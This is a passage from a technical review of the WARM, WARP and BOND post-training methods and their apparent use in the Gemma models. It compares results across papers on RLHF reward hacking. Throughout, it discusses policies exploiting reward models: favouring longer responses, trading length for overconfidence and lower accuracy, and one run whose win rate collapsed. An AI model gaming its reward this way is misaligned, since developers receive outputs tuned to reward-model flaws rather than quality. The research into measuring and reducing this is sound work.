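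Merging also discards the disagreement between models, which could indicate that a score is unreliable. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation, but cite earlier work in which a plain average of scores often did about as well as methods that account for disagreement. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05) on ordinary responses from an SFT model, but a correlation of −0.70 on responses generated to make the models disagree. Disagreement is therefore most informative when the policy has moved far from the training data, which is also when reward hacking is most likely.

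### Later tests by other researchers

The most direct independent test of WARM comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and compared WARM with other remedies for reward hacking. Their own method, PAR, converts the reward into the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats a reference response, so the reward cannot exceed 1. Among the other methods, Minmax rescales the reward to a fixed range and LSC flattens it at high values. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results.

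| Training method | Win rate against the SFT model, adjusted for length | Response length relative to the SFT model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.0% | 1.00 | 4.56 |
| PPO with one ordinary reward model | 0.1% | 2.23 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1.19 | 4.73 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1.73 | 4.82 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 1.29 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.34 | 5.06 |

(MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions that a model grades from 1 to 10.)

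WARM prevented a complete collapse here, on a different task and with a different judge from the original experiments, which supports the claim that it reduces reward hacking. Still, the 0.1% baseline is unusually weak because it describes the policy at the end of training, after its win rate had risen and then fallen. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of the damage. Minmax and PAR also did better than WARM on both measures, with only one reward model to train. Fu and colleagues had an interest in PAR coming out ahead, but not in Minmax, a simple rescaling.

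Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preference labels and training a new reward model in each. They compared using only the latest reward model with averaging the parameters of all of them, averaging their scores, or taking the lowest score. The choice made no significant difference except at intermediate KL divergences. Their setup differed from WARM's in that the reward models came from successive rounds with different data and had only 70 or 160 million parameters. Each also started with a random scoring layer, whereas Ramé and colleagues gave all their models the same trained one. Still, the results suggest that averaging adds little when fresh labels already keep the reward model up to date.

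Two papers from 2026 cite WARM without testing it, but both have findings relevant to the errors it doesn't correct. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) left WARM out of their comparison because it requires training several reward models. They trained an ordinary reward model on Gemma 2 9B and gave it longer and shorter versions of the same answers. It scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time, while a model unaffected by length would do so about half the time. If other reward models trained from the same base and data also favor longer answers, averaging their weights won't remove that bias.

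A developer could add a separate penalty for length, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace excess length with another problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of different strengths. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

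Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing the trained policy as well as the reward model, and measuring several possible biases at once. The WARM experiments tested the trained policies by judging the summaries they wrote after RLHF. The experiments didn't track length or confidence, so it is unclear whether the WARM policies won partly by appealing to biases that the reward models and the PaLM-L judge shared.

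## WARP and BOND: experiments on Gemma policies and their use in released models

WARM changes only the reward model. Dadashi's other two papers from 2024 change how the policy learns, and both tested their methods on Gemma. In June, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging policies at three points during and after RLHF. In July, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a policy to write in one attempt the kind of response that best-of-N sampling would pick. Dadashi is the fourth of WARP's ten authors and the second of BOND's twenty.

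### WARP's moving anchor

WARP replaces the fixed SFT anchor with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own parameters. The anchor starts as the SFT model and shifts slightly towards the current policy after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

With the team's setting of μ = 0.01, the SFT parameters have 37% of the weight in the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the anchor trails it by about 99 steps.

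A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can go, while a moving one limits how fast. To see why, take an approximation from *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) for two policies that are close together:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}) \approx F\,(\theta - \theta')$$

Here $\theta'$ denotes the anchor's parameters, and the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the policy's output probabilities. The pull towards the anchor grows with the gap between policy and anchor. If the anchor is fixed, this gap widens during training until the penalty cancels the reward gradient and progress stalls. A moving anchor lets the policy keep improving because the gap reflects mainly the last hundred or so steps. But the penalty then no longer ties the policy to the SFT model, and the policy's KL divergence from that model can grow without limit.

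Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of anchor by training Gemma 7B with REINFORCE on conversation prompts for up to 9,000 steps.

| Anchor | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the team stopped the run |
| SFT model | 0.01 | reward levelled off at about −0.46 |
| SFT model | 0.1 | reward levelled off at about −0.62 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | matched β = 0.01 at low KL, then reached higher rewards |

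### Merging separately trained policies

For the second step, the team trains several policies from the same starting model, each with its own moving anchor. In the main experiments there were two, and they differed only in the order of the prompts. The merge works on each policy's update, $\delta^m = \theta^m - \theta_{\text{init}}$, which is everything that training changed. For two policies, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) gives

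$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

where Ω is the angle between the updates and λ = 0.5 weights them equally.

Suppose the two updates are perpendicular and each has length 1, say (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the merged policy is closer to the start than either of the policies being merged. Spherical interpolation multiplies each update by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which gives (0.71, 0.71), with length 1.

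In practice, the updates from different Gemma runs were nearly perpendicular, with angles close to 90° throughout the model's 28 layers. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that runs diverge more in reinforcement learning because each policy learns from its own responses rather than from a shared set of examples.

Merging two policies by SLERP produced a higher reward than either had alone, at a slightly higher KL, while plain averaging mainly lowered the KL. But the two methods differ less than the formula suggests, because halfway between two updates of equal length, SLERP gives the plain average scaled up, by a factor of 1.41 when the updates are at 90°. A developer could get almost the same model by scaling up the plain average. When the team tried this, the two methods performed similarly at low KL, but SLERP remained better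 at high KL, perhaps because the team applied it to each layer separately, with a different angle in each.

### Interpolating back and repeating

The merged policy has a high reward but is also far from where it started. WARP's third step moves it part of the way back:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

The interpolated model is the merged policy at η = 1 and the starting model at η = 0. In the experiments, the KL fell by a larger proportion than the reward as η decreased, so the intermediate models had a higher reward than the original training runs at the same KL. The paper derives the behaviour of the KL by assuming that the model responds almost linearly to small parameter changes, but relies on observation for the reward.

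Interpolating back helped much less with a single policy than with policies merged from separate runs, and averaging four checkpoints from that single run didn't help. Merging up to five policies gave better results than merging two.

The procedure can then start again from the interpolated model, usually with η = 0.3. A second round that began from η = 0.5 did better at high KL, and one from 0.3 did better below a KL of about 65. Wolf and colleagues, whose study of iterated RLHF included the same interpolation as one way to start each round, warn about the extreme case of η = 1, where each round continues from the last policy. Undesirable behaviour from an earlier round may persist if later training can't remove it, and the policy's responses may lose so much variety that later rounds achieve nothing. Keeping only 30% of each update should reduce both risks but doesn't eliminate them.

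### Results on Gemma 7B

The KL and reward curves are seriously limited because the same reward model trained the policies and scored them, so a rising reward could mean better responses or more reward hacking. The team had used the largest reward model available, which left no stronger one to score the policies independently. The WARM experiments had avoided this problem by using a separate control model.

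For that reason, Ramé and colleagues also compared responses side by side with those of three Mistral models. A response rated "slightly better" scored 0.5, "better" 1 and "much better" 1.5. Worse responses received the corresponding negative scores, and ties scored zero.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
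| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third iteration | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A policy would score 0.18 if raters found it slightly better in 68% of comparisons and slightly worse in 32%. The gap between the REINFORCE and WARP rows is the fairest measure of what merging added, because these policies came from the same project. The gap was modest but consistent across all three opponents, and it stopped growing after the third iteration. The paper gives no error margins for these scores and doesn't identify the raters, though it cites work on using language models as judges.

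Length may account for some of the gain, because judges often favour longer responses, and responses from the third iteration were longer than those from the first at the same KL. In a separate experiment, the team partly remedied this with a penalty of 0.0005 times the response's length. Merging one policy trained with the penalty and one trained without it shortened the responses and improved the trade-off between reward and KL, perhaps because the two policies differed more.

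On standard benchmarks, the third iteration did better than Gemma 1.1 7B on all six tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 1.1 7B | WARP, third iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | harder mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | short programs | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH | varied difficult questions | 53.1 | 58.8 |
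| MMLU | knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |

These gains are harder to dismiss as reward hacking, because the answers are right or wrong regardless of how the reward model scores them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of WARP, because the table has no row for the plain REINFORCE policy, and Gemma 1.1 may have had different fine-tuning data and a different reward model.

WARP also requires more compute than a single training run. Three iterations, with two policies each, took 46,000 training steps in total, about five times the 9,000 of a single run, though the separate runs can proceed in parallel. Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug" because it gives developers a way to improve post-training by using more computing power. Their argument would be stronger with a comparison to ordinary RLHF using the same amount of compute.

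### BOND and the best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N sampling needs N responses for every prompt, and BOND moves that cost into training. Its target is the distribution of responses that best-of-N sampling would produce. Ignoring ties, this is

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \times N\, p(y)^{N-1}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $p(y)$ is the share of its responses to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. For N = 4, the multiplier works out as follows.

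| Rank of the response among the original policy's | Multiplier on its probability |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 2.9 |
| Median | 0.5 |
| 10th percentile | 0.004 |

Best-of-N can make a response at most four times as likely, but it almost eliminates poor ones. It is therefore better at removing bad responses than at promoting exceptional ones.

The formula has the same form as the best policy in ordinary RLHF, which multiplies the anchor's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Ignoring ties again, the two are identical if the reward is $\log p(y)$ and β is 1/(N − 1), so N = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. This reward depends only on a response's rank among responses to the same prompt, which suits Bradley-Terry scores because they can't be compared across prompts. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks also makes reward hacking less likely. A response with an extremely high score gains nothing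 beyond what its rank gives it, but if the reward model ranks padded responses first, BOND will still train the policy to pad.

### Jeffreys divergence

To move the policy towards the target, BOND needs a measure of the distance between them. KL divergence gives different results in its two directions, and BOND uses a weighted sum of both, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

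Training on the forward KL (the first term) alone penalizes bad responses only weakly, while training on the backward KL alone can make the policy repetitive. Suppose best-of-N sampling would choose response A or response B about half the time each. A policy that always writes A has a backward KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces B. Another policy writes A and B a quarter of the time each, and the other half of the time writes a bad response that best-of-N would choose once in a thousand. Its forward KL is about 0.7 and its backward KL is about 2.8.

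Sessa and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles with N = 8, using small T5 models and a factual consistency reward from earlier work Dadashi co-wrote. Training with equal weights on the forward and backward terms reduced both divergences and improved the rank of the policy's summaries about as much as training with the backward term alone. The forward term alone improved the rank less.

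### J-BOND

A large N would make training slow, since each sample from the target requires N responses. The team's solution is to repeat a small step. Choosing the better of two responses, each of which was itself the better of two, is the same as choosing the best of four. Ten such rounds amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version of the algorithm, J-BOND, works like this:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes one response and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
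2. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, as in SFT. This handles the forward KL.
3. The policy's own response gets a reward of −2.77 if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. A REINFORCE update with a KL penalty then handles the backward KL.
4. The anchor moves slightly towards the policy, by the same moving average as in WARP but with μ = 0.02.

The value −2.77 is −log 16. A response of median quality loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, or log 0.5, which matches the theoretical reward for a median response. An optional extra KL penalty slows the policy further, and it improved the balance between reward and KL in tests on Gemma 2B.

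On Gemma 7B, the team compared J-BOND with REINFORCE at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE's results depended heavily on β. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL grew steadily, and it achieved more reward for a given KL than REINFORCE did at any of the four values. J-BOND doesn't require choosing β in advance, but the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

The REINFORCE runs used a fixed anchor, so this comparison changed both the algorithm and the anchor. The WARP results suggest that the anchor could explain much of the difference. In the side-by-side tests, REINFORCE with a moving anchor scored almost exactly the same as Gemma 1.1 7B, a model that Google had trained with J-BOND. The two may have differed in data and reward model, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that imitating best-of-N adds much once the anchor moves. The experiments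 in *BOND* also measured success with the training reward. The abstract claims gains on several benchmarks, but the experiments section includes no benchmark scores.

In J-BOND, the team did isolate the effect of how the anchor is updated. An anchor that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps produced the same rise in reward as a moving-average anchor, but a much higher KL. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes RLHF on a Gemma 9B model with a moving-average anchor and a reward based on the estimated probability that one response beats another. Because the anchor is one component of a larger system there, the paper is better evidence that the idea is still used than that it helps.

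### From the papers to the released models

Sessa and colleagues write that J-BOND was the algorithm used to fine-tune both sizes of Gemma 1.1, as well as RecurrentGemma, which has a different architecture, and the programming model CodeGemma 1.1. J-BOND is therefore the "novel reinforcement learning algorithm" that appears unnamed in the revised *Gemma* report. The 7B model's improvement against Mistral from version 1.0 to 1.1 coincided with the switch from REINFORCE to J-BOND and the other changes in that release.

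| Release | Reinforcement learning algorithm | Averaging of models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | a variant of REINFORCE | none mentioned |
| Gemma 1.1 | J-BOND | none mentioned, apart from J-BOND's moving anchor |
| Gemma 2 | similar to Gemma 1.1's | runs with different hyperparameters, citing WARP |
| Gemma 3 | based on an improved version of BOND | improved versions of WARM and WARP |

*Gemma 2* describes its algorithm as similar to Gemma 1.1's, so the algorithm was probably a form of J-BOND. If so, Gemma 2 was trained with a moving anchor, which is the first of WARP's three steps. Gemma 2's averaging of runs with different hyperparameters resembles the second step, although the WARP experiments mostly varied only the order of the prompts.

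Gemma 2's use of the third step is less certain. The report describes averaging "the models obtained after each phase". If this means averaging the SFT model with the RLHF model, it is the same operation as WARP's interpolation towards the start. It could also mean that the team merged several SFT models and, separately, several RLHF models. The report doesn't specify whether the averaging was plain or spherical, or whether the team repeated the procedure, so Gemma 2 may have used all of WARP or only its general idea.

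Eight of WARP's ten authors, including Dadashi, Ramé and Hussenot, are core contributors or technical leads of Gemma 2. They would have known the method in detail, which makes a close adaptation plausible, but the overlap between the teams doesn't show which steps they chose for the release.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* is the only one of these reports to name all three methods. It confirms that the policy learned from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, but it doesn't explain what the team improved in WARM, WARP or BOND. The policy also received rewards for code that ran correctly and for correct answers to mathematics problems. These rewards are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The 27B model's score on MATH rose from 55.6 in Gemma 2 to 89.0 in Gemma 3. The mathematics rewards may well account for much of that increase, though the new pre-training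 and improved distillation from a larger teacher may also have contributed. The report has no ablation separating these effects from those of BOND and WARP.
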